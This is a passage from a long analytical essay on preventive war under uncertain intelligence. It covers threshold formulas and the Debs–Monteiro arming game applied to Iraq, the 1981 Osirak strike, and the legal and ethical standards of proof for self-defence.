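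The formula supports him on the policy. A leader who expected the war to cost $60 billion and avert a loss of $2 trillion would have needed a probability below 3 percent to call it off. Nobody could honestly have given one so low in early 2003, even after ElBaradei's report. With a realistic cost estimate, a fall in the probability from 90 percent to 60 or 30 could have changed the decision. In that case, the mistake about the cost did more harm than the mistake about the weapons, although the inquiries into the intelligence received far more attention.

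The political scientist David Lake, whose explanation Debs and Monteiro dispute, blames both mistakes on bias and self-delusion. As they summarize his argument, Washington failed to get the best information on what a war would cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs. If he is right, better intelligence would have achieved little, because officials would have ignored it too. Debs and Monteiro answer that the United States could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi program in time. That uncertainty is a reason to worry about an undetected program, but it does not excuse giving so little weight to three months of inspections.

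Joshua Rovner gives intelligence a larger role in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders who publicly commit to a disputed policy press intelligence agencies to support it, and that this happened over Iraq in 2002. The Robb-Silberman commission found no such pressure, but it looked mainly for analysts who had changed a judgment on demand, while Rovner includes subtler influence. On his account, an honest estimate would have mattered more to Congress and the public, who were still undecided, than to Bush, who had largely made up his mind. Congress might have authorized the war anyway, but it would have known that the agencies disagreed.

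Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, described several motives for the invasion. In 2003 he told *Vanity Fair* that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on, but he also named terrorism and Saddam's treatment of Iraqis as fundamental concerns. His remark does not show that the weapons were a pretext, though some people think they were never the real motive. Readers who commented on Debs and Monteiro's post objected that it left out the hope of officials and their neoconservative allies that removing Saddam would spread democracy through the Middle East.

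If removing Saddam was worth B for reasons unrelated to weapons, the threshold falls from C/(sL) to (C − B)/(sL). With a cost C of 20, a prevented loss L of 100 and a war certain to succeed (s = 1), a B of 15 lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 5 percent. If B is 20 or more, the war is worth fighting whether or not the weapons exist, so inspection findings would not change the decision.

Bush's demands suggest that B was large. In Cincinnati he required Iraq to disarm, end its support for terrorism, stop persecuting civilians, end illicit trade and account for people missing since the Gulf War, and he said it could avoid conflict only by taking all these steps. On March 17, 2003, he gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. By then Iraq could no longer have prevented an invasion by proving that it had disarmed.

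## When the suspected state reacts

The probability p that a state has a weapons program depends partly on the action threshold p*, because a government thinking about building a bomb will consider how much evidence its enemy needs before attacking. The calculations so far have left out this effect and used a fixed p, as a doctor can when deciding whether to operate, since a patient's chance of having cancer doesn't depend on the doctor's threshold for surgery.

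Political scientists study this kind of interaction as bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how theorists came to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than mainly as a pursuit of victory. Because war is destructive, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and theorists try to explain why the sides fail to reach it. Debs and Monteiro summarize the two usual explanations. Each side may know too little about the other's strength or resolve, or a state that expects to become stronger may be unable to commit to not exploiting its strength later.

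*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) treats changes in strength as the result of a decision to arm. A state makes that decision knowing that its enemy may attack to stop it. The older theory treated changes in strength as things that simply happen, as when one economy outgrows another.

### A game between two governments

The simplest version of their game has two periods and two players, a government and a target that it suspects.

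1. The target secretly decides whether to arm, at a cost of k. The weapon will be ready only in the second period.
2. If the target is arming, the government gets proof of it with probability ps. If the target is not arming, no proof ever appears.
3. The government attacks or makes a peaceful offer. An attack costs it C and is sure to stop the weapon.
4. If the target armed and the government did not attack, the target gains E in the second period at the government's expense.

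The costs and gains are shares of what the two states are bargaining over, which is worth 1 in each period. Seeing no proof is ambiguous, because the target may be arming undetected or not arming at all.

| Condition | The target | The government |
|---|---|---|
| E is at most k | Does not arm | Keeps the peace |
| E is above k but at most C | Arms | Accepts it |
| E is above both, and (1 − ps)E is at most k | Does not arm | Would attack only on proof, so keeps the peace |
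| E is above both, and (1 − ps)E is above k | Sometimes arms | Attacks on proof, and sometimes without it |

Good detection can prevent war even when the weapon is worth building and worth fighting over. The target gains E only if it escapes detection, so arming brings it at most (1 − ps)E on average. If that is no more than k, the target has no reason to arm, and the government has no reason to attack without proof. With perfect detection this condition always holds, which is why Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails under perfect information no matter how large the possible shift in power.

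When detection is poor, neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the target never armed, the government would never attack without proof, and the target could then gain by arming. If the target always armed, the government would always attack, and the target would have wasted its money. In the only stable outcome, the target sometimes arms and the government sometimes attacks without proof. The percentages can describe how unsure each side is of the other, even though no cabinet decides on war at random.

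Suppose the government keeps the peace with probability r when it sees no proof. Arming is then exactly worth its cost to the target when (1 − ps)rE = k, which gives

r = k/((1 − ps)E).

If the target arms with probability q, the government's belief after seeing no proof is

p = q(1 − ps)/(1 − q·ps).

Attacking costs C and holding back has an expected loss of pE, so the government is indifferent when p = C/E. Putting this value into the equation for p and solving for q gives

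q = 1/(ps + (1 − ps)E/C).

If an attack is sure to work and prevents a loss of E, the earlier action threshold, C/(sL), becomes C/E. The target arms just often enough that an ambiguous signal leaves the government exactly at this threshold. If the target armed more often, the government would attack every time, and if it armed less often, the government would never attack without proof.

Take E = 0.5, C = 0.1, k = 0.05 and ps = 0.6. The threshold is 20 percent. The target arms 38 percent of the time, and an ambiguous signal leads to an attack 75 percent of the time. In 1,300 such disputes, the average results would be these:

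| | Target is arming | Target is not arming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after proof | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Attack without proof | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Peace | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |

The government sees no proof in 1,000 disputes, and the target is arming in 200 of them, or 20 percent, which is exactly the threshold. It attacks 1,050 times, and 600 of those attacks, or 57 percent, are false alarms. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" rather than "accidental", because the government starts them deliberately but picks the wrong target.

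The political scientist William Spaniel points out that the government does no better on average than if it had gone to war. Here it keeps the peace in about a fifth of disputes, but the losses from targets that arm undetected offset the gain from holding back. Its expected loss is therefore 0.1 per dispute, the same as the loss from an attack.

### How much better detection helps

The next table changes only the chance of detection.

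| Chance of detection (ps) | Target arms | Attack after an ambiguous signal | Attack overall | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 60% | 38% | 75% | 81% | 57% |
| 80% | 56% | 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 90% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection makes attacks rarer and less often mistaken, as Debs and Monteiro prove for the general case. But the target also arms more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough to stop it from arming at all. An absence of proof is more reassuring when intelligence is good, so the target can arm more often before an ambiguous signal brings the government to its threshold for attacking.

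At a detection rate just below 90 percent, the target would arm about 71 percent of the time, and at 90 percent it would never arm. Real governments would be unlikely to change so abruptly, and neither side would know the detection rate to within a few points, so the direction of the results is more believable than the exact figures. Still, raising the detection rate from 30 to 60 percent barely reduces the number of attacks, so an intelligence service may have to improve a great deal before anyone is much safer.

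Inspections can also help by making weapons more expensive to build. Spaniel argues that the most likely places to build a weapon are also the cheapest, and that inspectors effectively close them off. In the example, raising the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the detection rate needed for peace from 90 percent to 80 percent. Inspectors may therefore be useful even if they never find anything, and a government that judges them only by what they find will miss this benefit.

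### Why effective attacks are more often mistaken

In a longer version of the game, the two states face the same choice in every period, and an attack keeps the target from arming for a fixed number of periods, which Debs and Monteiro call the effectiveness of the war. They show that where the government sometimes attacks without proof, more effective attacks lead to fewer wars, but a larger share of those wars is mistaken.

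In the two-period game, an attack that keeps the target disarmed for longer costs less per period of safety, so making attacks more effective has much the same effect as lowering their cost.

| Cost of attacking (C) | Threshold (p*) | Target arms | Attack overall | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 63% | 84% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 38% | 81% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 22% | 78% | 75% |
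| 0.025 | 5% | 12% | 77% | 86% |

As the government has less to lose from attacking, its threshold for attacking falls, and the target knows this and arms less often. The government still attacks after 75 percent of ambiguous signals, because that rate depends on what the target stands to gain and lose, not on what the government would lose by attacking. But more of those signals now come from innocent states.

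A powerful air force therefore deters some weapons programs and also makes any given strike more likely to hit a state that has no program. Officials who consider only how well their bombs work may lower their threshold for striking without lowering their estimate of the threat, even though their strength is also a reason to lower that estimate.

The "fewer wars" claim applies only to disputes in which the government was already willing to attack. If attacking would harm the government more than the weapon would, the government never attacks. Making an attack more effective or less harmful to the government can then lead to war in such a dispute. This is why Debs and Monteiro can also argue that American military dominance after the Cold War made preventive war more likely.

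### How well the model fits Iraq

Debs and Monteiro used their model to explain the invasion of Iraq, and David Lake objected on the blog The Duck of Minerva. He thought the model was a useful addition to bargaining theory but missed essential parts of the Iraq war. Lake had praised bargaining theory in an earlier article, *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, for directing attention to the strategic nature of all wars.

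Lake questioned whether there was any uncertainty in 2002 and 2003, when nearly everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. If a government feels certain, it acts as if it had full information, even if that information is wrong. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were uncertain whether Iraq was arming.

That answer describes the officials' doubts, but they still differed from the government in the model. The probability that government assigns to a weapons program after an ambiguous signal equals C/E, which is 1 percent if American leaders expected a war to be a hundredth as bad as facing a nuclear Iraq. With a 60 percent chance of detection, the target would arm only about 2 percent of the time, and if the government attacked after most ambiguous signals, roughly 97 percent of its attacks would be mistaken. Officials who reasoned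 this way would have invaded expecting to find nothing, but the real officials expected to find weapons. The model is therefore better at explaining how a small chance of a program might justify war than at explaining what American officials believed.

Debs and Monteiro added, in their reply to Spaniel, that worry about future attempts might have been enough to cause war even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no program. Their own longer game gives this claim little support, because a government that knows the target isn't arming now can still attack in the next period, and the game includes no closing window of opportunity that would make it hurry.

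Lake also objected that the model takes the cost of war as given, while the administration got it badly wrong. He argued that officials judged the war's effectiveness only by whether it removed Saddam, and ignored the anarchy that might follow and the cost of governing the country. Debs and Monteiro replied that misperception did not really cause the war, because the war could have happened without it. That holds only if officials would still have invaded had they estimated the cost accurately, which is doubtful given the war's actual cost.

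Spaniel objected instead that the two sides in the model never bargain over the weapons program itself. The government could offer the target slightly less than the weapon would bring it, and the target would accept because it would save the cost of arming. This would work even if nobody could observe whether the target armed. In the example, though, the offer would have to be worth about 0.45, while the government would lose only 0.1 by attacking. Debs and Monteiro's longer game includes concessions and has the same difficulty. Concessions can persuade the target not to arm, but they also make attack more tempting, because an attack disarms the target without them.

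Another assumption affects the results just as much. The government in the model offers the target no more than it would get by fighting, so the target has nothing to lose from a war. Suppose instead that war would leave the target worse off than peace by an amount X. Since arming makes an attack more likely, peace then needs only

(1 − ps)E ≤ k + ps·X.

In the example, an X of 0.25 is enough to prevent both arming and war without better detection. Most rulers have a lot to lose from an invasion, so the model's predictions about them are too pessimistic. But a government that demands as much as it can loses this advantage, because a ruler who must give up power to avoid a war, as Saddam finally had to, has little left to protect by staying disarmed.

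### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Lake found it puzzling that Saddam never tried harder to prove that he had no active weapons programs. In the Debs-Monteiro model, a target that isn't arming has no way to prove it, so it never has to decide whether to offer proof. A real state may be able to provide some proof and prefer not to.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modeled a small power that may have advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. The big power may be peaceful, may attack regardless of what it learns, or may be an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. Fear of the opportunist gives the small power a reason to arm, or at least to hide whether it is armed.

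As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the big power is peaceful, a 20 percent chance that it is an opportunist, and a 10 percent chance that it will attack regardless. An attack does the small power 100 units of harm if it is unarmed and 60 if it is armed.

| | Expected loss if unarmed | Expected loss if armed | Value of being armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal everything | 30 | 6 | 24 |
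| Nobody knows, and doubt deters half the opportunists | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Weapons are worth a third as much to the small power if it can keep secret whether it has them, so it is less likely to arm. Inspections can therefore encourage the arming they are meant to prevent. Once inspectors have confirmed that the small power is unarmed, the big power cannot credibly promise to leave it alone. It can in effect make that promise by doing without inspections.

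Armed states may have reasons for secrecy too. If a state announces that it has the weapon, others may think it is reckless and would share weapons with terrorists, and they may attack it. Baliga and Sjöström cite Israel, whose silence about its nuclear weapons gives it a deterrent without inviting sanctions or an arms race. They also quote a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that a clear statement that his country had the bomb might cause the United States to act.

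Ambiguity is risky because a big power that has to guess will sometimes attack a state that could hit back. If arming is so expensive that an openly unarmed state would stay unarmed anyway, secrecy doesn't prevent any arming, and the big power is better off with inspections. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes, so its case against inspections does not depend on their being fooled.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that better information favors peace, while Baliga and Sjöström conclude that it can favor arming. They differ because the attacker's motive differs: in Debs and Monteiro's model a stronger state attacks to stop a weapon, while in Baliga and Sjöström's an opportunist attacks because there is no weapon. A state facing both kinds of enemy cannot reassure the first that it is unarmed without tempting the second to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple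 adversaries* models this situation and derives conditions under which the state's best choice is to stay ambiguous.

Saddam described his position in much the same way in FBI interviews after his capture, which the National Security Archive (2009) published. According to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, he said in June 2004 that he had kept UN inspectors out because he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond. He thought inspectors would show the Iranians where they could do Iraq the most damage, according to History News Network's *Documents Show Iraqi Dictator's Fears*.

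Saddam was a prisoner explaining a decision that had ruined him, so his account may be self-serving. But Baliga and Sjöström cite a separate account of what he told his inner circle while he was still in power. He told them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

Saddam Hussein's fear of Iran explains his years of refusing inspections better than it explains the war. He had let inspectors back in by the end of 2002, and Debs and Monteiro point out that he had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade without an invasion. His fear still makes the earlier refusals weaker evidence of a weapons program, since even a disarmed Iraq would have had a reason to keep inspectors out.

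### When both sides fear an attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

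The threshold formula applies to both states. Suppose each state's loss would be 100 if it were hit first, 40 if it struck first, and zero if there were peace. It should strike if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 percent. If each side puts that chance at 30 percent, neither strikes. If a threatening speech or a movement of bombers raises one side's estimate to 45 percent, that side has a reason to attack. If the other side realizes this, it has a reason to attack sooner.

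In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) trace the idea to Thucydides and Thomas Hobbes, who both listed fear as a motive for war alongside greed and honor. A state without the suspected weapon can seldom gain much by attacking a great power first, so fear is more likely to make it arm than attack.

A small number of aggressive states may be enough to start this process. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models a situation in which nearly every player would most like neither side to arm, but would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed opponent. There is a small chance that a player will arm no matter what, and under some conditions that chance makes an arms race certain.

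Suppose that 5 percent of governments always arm. Each of the others arms if it thinks the chance that its opponent will arm is above some threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent. Governments with thresholds below 5 percent arm as a precaution, which brings the share that arms to 13 percent. Governments with thresholds below 13 percent then arm too, which raises the share to 25 percent, and further rounds raise it to 45, 77 and finally 100 percent. If none of the others had a threshold below 10 percent, the share would have stayed at 5 percent.

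Baliga and Sjöström also found that if players who always arm are rare enough, talks can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, even though talking binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. In their 2008 model, by contrast, a tough message that triggers inspections always makes arming more likely. What a government says to a state it suspects can therefore change the probability the government is trying to estimate.

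Mutual fear does not fully explain war, however. States have nobody to protect them and so grow suspicious of one another, but Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two frightened governments would still both gain from a deal. A full explanation must therefore also include what stops them from making one.

### What the strike on Osirak did

The target can also react after an attack. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and that had not yet begun operating. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* describes the usual view that the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

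Reiter doubts this because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Israel estimated that it could make about 8 kilograms a year, France about 4, and the CIA 1. Even the most sophisticated small bomb needs 5 kilograms. Soon after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that making enough plutonium for one warhead would most likely have taken 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq had evaded all inspections.

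French technicians were at the reactor continuously, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. If the French had noticed, they could have stopped supplying fuel. Some people, including the former inspector Roger Richter, thought Iraq could have evaded the inspections, and Iraq did block inspections for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians remained on site throughout, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

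Israel had good reason to suspect that Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon. In 1975 he called the reactor purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979, according to Reiter, he ordered his scientists to build one. Yet in *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields helps reconcile these accounts by describing Iraq's desire for a bomb before the raid as more aspirational than operational. He quotes Braut-Hegghammer's article, which calls the effort "directionless and disorganized".

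According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), a US State Department assessment from August 1981 said that Israel's raid had temporarily set Iraq back but might have increased its interest in a bomb. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a US intelligence assessment, called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

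Braut-Hegghammer also finds effects in both directions. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but the secret program, though grossly inefficient, had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted it. Without that war, Israel's 1981 raid might not have looked like a success.

The threshold for a strike rises if the target might react by building the weapon in secret. In the earlier example, a strike causes a loss of 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 100, so the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose the strike stops any existing program but leaves a 30 percent chance that the target will later build the weapon, whether or not it had a program before. That adds an expected loss of 30 to every strike and raises the threshold to 50 percent.

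A program that goes underground is also harder to watch. In the Debs-Monteiro example, if the chance of detection falls from 60 to 30 percent, the share of attacks that are mistaken rises from 57 to 73 percent. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that outsiders may instead relax because they can no longer see anything.

She suggests in her policy brief that the effect of a strike depends on how far the program has advanced. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while a state that can make its own bomb material can rebuild quickly and has more reason to finish. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, since she counts just three raids aimed narrowly at nuclear sites: the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Osirak, and Israel's 2007 strike in Syria. If she is right, strikes work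 best early, when there is least evidence that a state intends to build a weapon, and a strike launched after the evidence has become strong may do little more than convince the target that it needs the bomb.

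## Standards of proof in law and ethics

Strikes on weapons programs may work best early, but international law lets a state use force on its own authority only late. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which nearly every state has accepted, bans "the threat or use of force" between states. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force against a threat to the peace, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

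In *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense*, the law professor O'Connell (2002) reads those words strictly, to mean that an attack must already have happened or be under way, and that owning a terrible weapon is not an attack. On this reading, no amount of evidence that an enemy is building a bomb would make a preventive strike lawful. A government with conclusive proof would still have to take it to the Security Council.

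Lawyers who favor a broader right of self-defense usually rely on the word "inherent" in Article 51. They argue that the article kept the right as it stood before 1945, when a state did not have to wait to be attacked. O'Connell answers that force was generally lawful in the nineteenth century and that states adopted the Charter to change this, so the word "inherent" can't restore a right that the rest of the treaty removed.

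### Imminence and false alarms

The older right of self-defense goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

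In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, Deeks (2015) found that many governments and scholars accept force against an attack that is imminent in the sense of Webster's *Caroline* formula. One minority would make a state wait until it is attacked, and another considers preventive attacks lawful. Taken literally, the formula is extremely demanding. Deeks cites the political scientist Michael Doyle, who could find virtually no use of force in history that satisfied it.

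The imminence standard reduces false alarms because an army that is about to attack usually has to do something visible first. Carnegie Endowment researchers defended it on this ground. Waxman, quoted by Deeks, argued that waiting until an attack is about to occur also gives a government time to try other means and is "more likely to expose an adversary's true intentions".

Suppose 100 governments each fear a rival, and five of the rivals will attack. Two of the 95 peaceful rivals mobilize their armies anyway, perhaps for an exercise.

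| Rule | Strikes | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike every feared rival | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Strike only after mobilization, if four of the five attackers mobilize visibly | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Strike only after mobilization, if one of the five does | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In the middle row, waiting for mobilization prevents 93 needless strikes and misses one attack. In the last row, waiting still prevents the 93 needless strikes but misses most of the attacks.

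Even visible preparation can mislead. In 1967 Egypt massed troops on Israel's border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground. Some scholars call Israel's strike the classic case of lawful self-defense against an imminent attack. O'Connell disagrees, writing that Israel claimed to have convincing intelligence that Egypt would attack, but that its evidence is now known to have been less than convincing.

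### Weapons that give no warning

The Bush administration's 2002 strategy rested on the point in the last row of that table, that terrorists and hostile states could deliver a nuclear or biological weapon without any mobilization. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood, whom Deeks quotes, partly agrees. He thinks a government can reasonably treat an attack with such weapons as imminent in circumstances where a conventional attack would not qualify, because the harm would be extreme and nobody could protect the population once the weapon was on its way.

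But Greenwood would also require evidence that the other side has the weapons and intends to use them. His argument therefore loosens the rule for attacking a finished arsenal. It gives little support for bombing a half-built centrifuge plant, because the speed of a missile doesn't make action urgent while the warhead is still years away.

Some lawyers would let a state use force only in the last window of opportunity in which it can still defend itself. In Deeks's example, a state may attack a storage site if it has concrete intelligence that the owner is about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not if it merely worries that this could happen some day. The threshold for striking falls as the window closes, so the rule permits force only when the consequences of error justify acting on the weakest evidence. Supporters of the rule try to prevent strikes on weak evidence by also requiring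 considerable certainty, but Deeks notes that they have trouble saying how much.

Doyle's first two tests are how lethal the threat is and how likely it is to materialize. Abraham Sofaer, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes almost the same pair and also asks whether peaceful alternatives have been exhausted. Multiplying lethality by likelihood gives the expected loss from holding back, so both men's legal tests contain much of the threshold formula. Critics object that a determined government could use such factors to justify any war.

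Other governments will use whatever rule one government adopts. Joyner (2008) reports in *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* that India's foreign minister said in 2003 that his country had "a much better case" for attacking Pakistan first than the United States had in Iraq. O'Connell argues that the United States has historically rejected a right to strike first partly because it did not want others to have one. A government that invokes a legal principle to lower its own threshold should take into account the strikes that other states will justify with that principle.

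### Waxman's objective test

Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, asked how the law should deal with intelligence that will never be good enough. He expected the hardest crises to involve evidence that is open to reasonable debate and that nobody can resolve with high certainty. Factories that make vaccines can also make germ weapons, states with weapons programs hide them, and some states without programs pretend to have them. In his 2012 post on Iran, Waxman wrote that some of these obstacles remained despite the intelligence reforms after Iraq and the change from Bush to Obama. Obama's campaign had said in 2008 that force should remain an option when intelligence was "good and defensible", and Waxman asked what intelligence would meet that standard.

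Waxman compares three approaches. On the traditional view, only the Security Council may authorize force against a suspected weapons program unless a specific attack is imminent. Unilateralists would let each state judge for itself. Waxman prefers a narrow exception to the Council's authority, under which a state may use force if doing so is necessary by an objective standard of reasonableness.

Strict UN Charter rules bar any single state from acting on doubtful evidence. This protects innocent states well and leaves guilty ones to the Security Council. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General endorsed the arrangement in 2004 and advised governments with "good evidence" for preventive action to bring it to the Council. Council members must still decide how likely a weapons program has to be before they act, and the panel did not define "good evidence" precisely enough to settle that.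 Any of the five permanent members can also veto a resolution for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Joyner observes that no one has yet persuaded the Council to authorize a preemptive or preventive attack on a weapons threat. He concludes that the rules on force should become political norms instead of binding law, a drastic remedy that would leave a suspected state with even less protection.

Waxman's test is objective: a government's belief must be one that a reasonable government would have reached from the same information. A subjective standard would have excused most of the officials who planned the Iraq war, because they sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons. Under the objective test, the October 2002 estimate might have passed when it was written, but it should have failed in March 2003, when it remained unrevised after three months of inspection reports.

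The test's weakness is that the attacker applies it to its own case. Waxman responds that states can combine the test with Security Council procedures so that each strengthens the other. Doyle's proposal is one way to do this, since it would require a state to go to the Council first but let it act without the Council's approval. The state would then at least learn whether anyone without a stake in the war found its argument convincing.

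### Past conduct and secrecy

Anyone who applies an objective test has to decide what to infer from a suspected state's record and from its refusal to answer questions. Waxman argues that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about how to balance risks and fight proliferation. For instance, a rule that presumes the worst of past violators might help find the truth and also give every state a reason to keep good records and let inspectors in.

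Such a presumption works very differently from ordinary evidence. Suppose that one in ten states with a certain kind of industry has a weapons program. If a history of cheating is three times as common among states with a program, it raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent. If those states are also twice as likely to refuse inspectors, a refusal raises it to 40 percent. Six in ten states with both a history of cheating and a refusal would still have no program. But if the burden of proof then moves to the suspect and it can't prove its innocence, the government will act as though it were certain that the state has a program.

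This happened with Iraq, both under Resolution 1441 and in the intelligence agencies' work. According to the Arms Control Association, the Robb-Silberman commission thought the belief that Saddam had weapons was reasonable given his past behavior, but that the agencies should not have turned it into a presumption.

The legal scholar Green explains in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* that the party relying on a fact normally has to establish it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice recognized that Britain could hardly collect evidence on territory that Albania controlled. Britain still had to prove its case, but the court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable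 doubt.

For weapons programs, the burden of proof could depend on the response being considered. It is sensible to make a past violator prove its innocence to avoid inspections or a ban on buying centrifuge parts, because a mistake does limited harm. That reasoning gives very little support for making it prove its innocence to avoid being bombed.

### How much proof

Green identifies four standards of proof in the decisions of international courts. The courts don't assign percentages to them, so the figures below are rough conventions. The last column follows from the threshold formula.

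| Standard | What the evidence must show | Approximate threshold | How many times as bad a false alarm must be as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Some indication that the claim is true | – | – |
| Preponderance | The claim is more likely true than not | 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing | It is substantially more likely true than not | 75% | 3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | It is virtually indisputable | 95% | 19 |

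O'Connell would let a state strike first only with clear and convincing evidence that an attack is under way, or that an enemy who has already attacked is preparing to do so again. She writes that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor if it had had clear and convincing evidence that the fleet had orders to attack. In *Rules of Evidence for the Use of Force*, she adds that clearer rules leave states less discretion and so are more likely to restrain them.

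Her standard is hard to justify by weighing the harms of a single decision, because few people would call a needless strike three times as bad as letting an enemy destroy a fleet or a city. The better argument for a high standard is that governments misjudge their own evidence. If officials deciding on a strike were as overconfident as those in Friedman's surveys, a rule demanding 90 percent would in practice give the same protection as a rule demanding slightly more than half. This argument depends on how overconfident officials are, and a government with well-calibrated analysts could fairly object that the rule would make it fail to act on too many real threats.

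The International Court of Justice has never stated a standard of proof for self-defense. In its 1986 ruling on the United States' claim to be defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, the court repeatedly called evidence "insufficient" without saying, Green complains, how much would be enough. The court was almost as vague in the 2003 Oil Platforms case. The United States had destroyed Iranian platforms after a mine damaged one of its frigates, and other mines found nearby bore Iranian serial numbers. The court called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, and ruled that the United States had not proved an Iranian attack.

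Green thinks a consistent standard was emerging from these two cases until the court contradicted it in 2005, in its judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But the court clearly held in that judgment that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits the article sets.

In a separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case, Judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote that "the graver the charge the more confidence there must be" in the evidence. The 2002 US National Security Strategy took nearly the opposite position, that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting under uncertainty. The formula can accommodate both because the two decisions involve different losses. A judge deciding who fired a missile years ago can no longer prevent the attack, so a grave charge mainly raises the harm of a wrong verdict. A president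 deciding whether to strike may still be able to prevent the harm, so a graver threat raises the loss from failing to act if the threat is real. Courtroom standards are therefore a poor guide to how probable a threat must be before a government acts, though they are a good guide to how it should defend its decision afterward.

Some governments have chosen a looser phrase. Between 2016 and 2017 the chief legal officers of Britain and Australia and the State Department's legal adviser all said that a state needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. They were discussing terrorists and other non-state groups. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) argued that this falls below even the preponderance standard, since police and prosecutors use similar words for opening an investigation. That reading is probably too harsh, because the phrase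 comes from an article by the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, whose footnote requires a conclusion that credible information can support "with a high degree of confidence". But the footnote was not in the passages the three officials quoted, and a government in a hurry will remember the phrase without the confidence requirement.

### Attacking on a probability

If a state strikes on evidence that gives a 60 percent probability of weapons intent, it will hit an innocent country four times in ten. Many people feel that this is wrong regardless of how the expected losses compare, because the people killed in those countries have done nothing to deserve it.

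The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) that a person becomes liable to defensive killing by being responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Someone else's suspicion, however reasonable, can't make that person liable. Even if a weapons program exists, not everyone nearby is responsible for it. Suppose an air strike would kill 50 people, 20 of whom would be working on the weapon if there is one. If the probability that there is one is 60 percent, the strike kills on average 12 people who are building a weapon and 38 who are not.

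David Rodin makes two objections to preventive war in *The Problem with Prevention* (2007). The first is that self-defense responds to a wrong that somebody is committing, and a state that may attack in some future year is not yet committing one. The second is that a government cannot justify starting a war by its good consequences, because they are too uncertain. The second objection is easier to answer than the first, because the results of holding back are also uncertain, a point John Quiggin conceded earlier.

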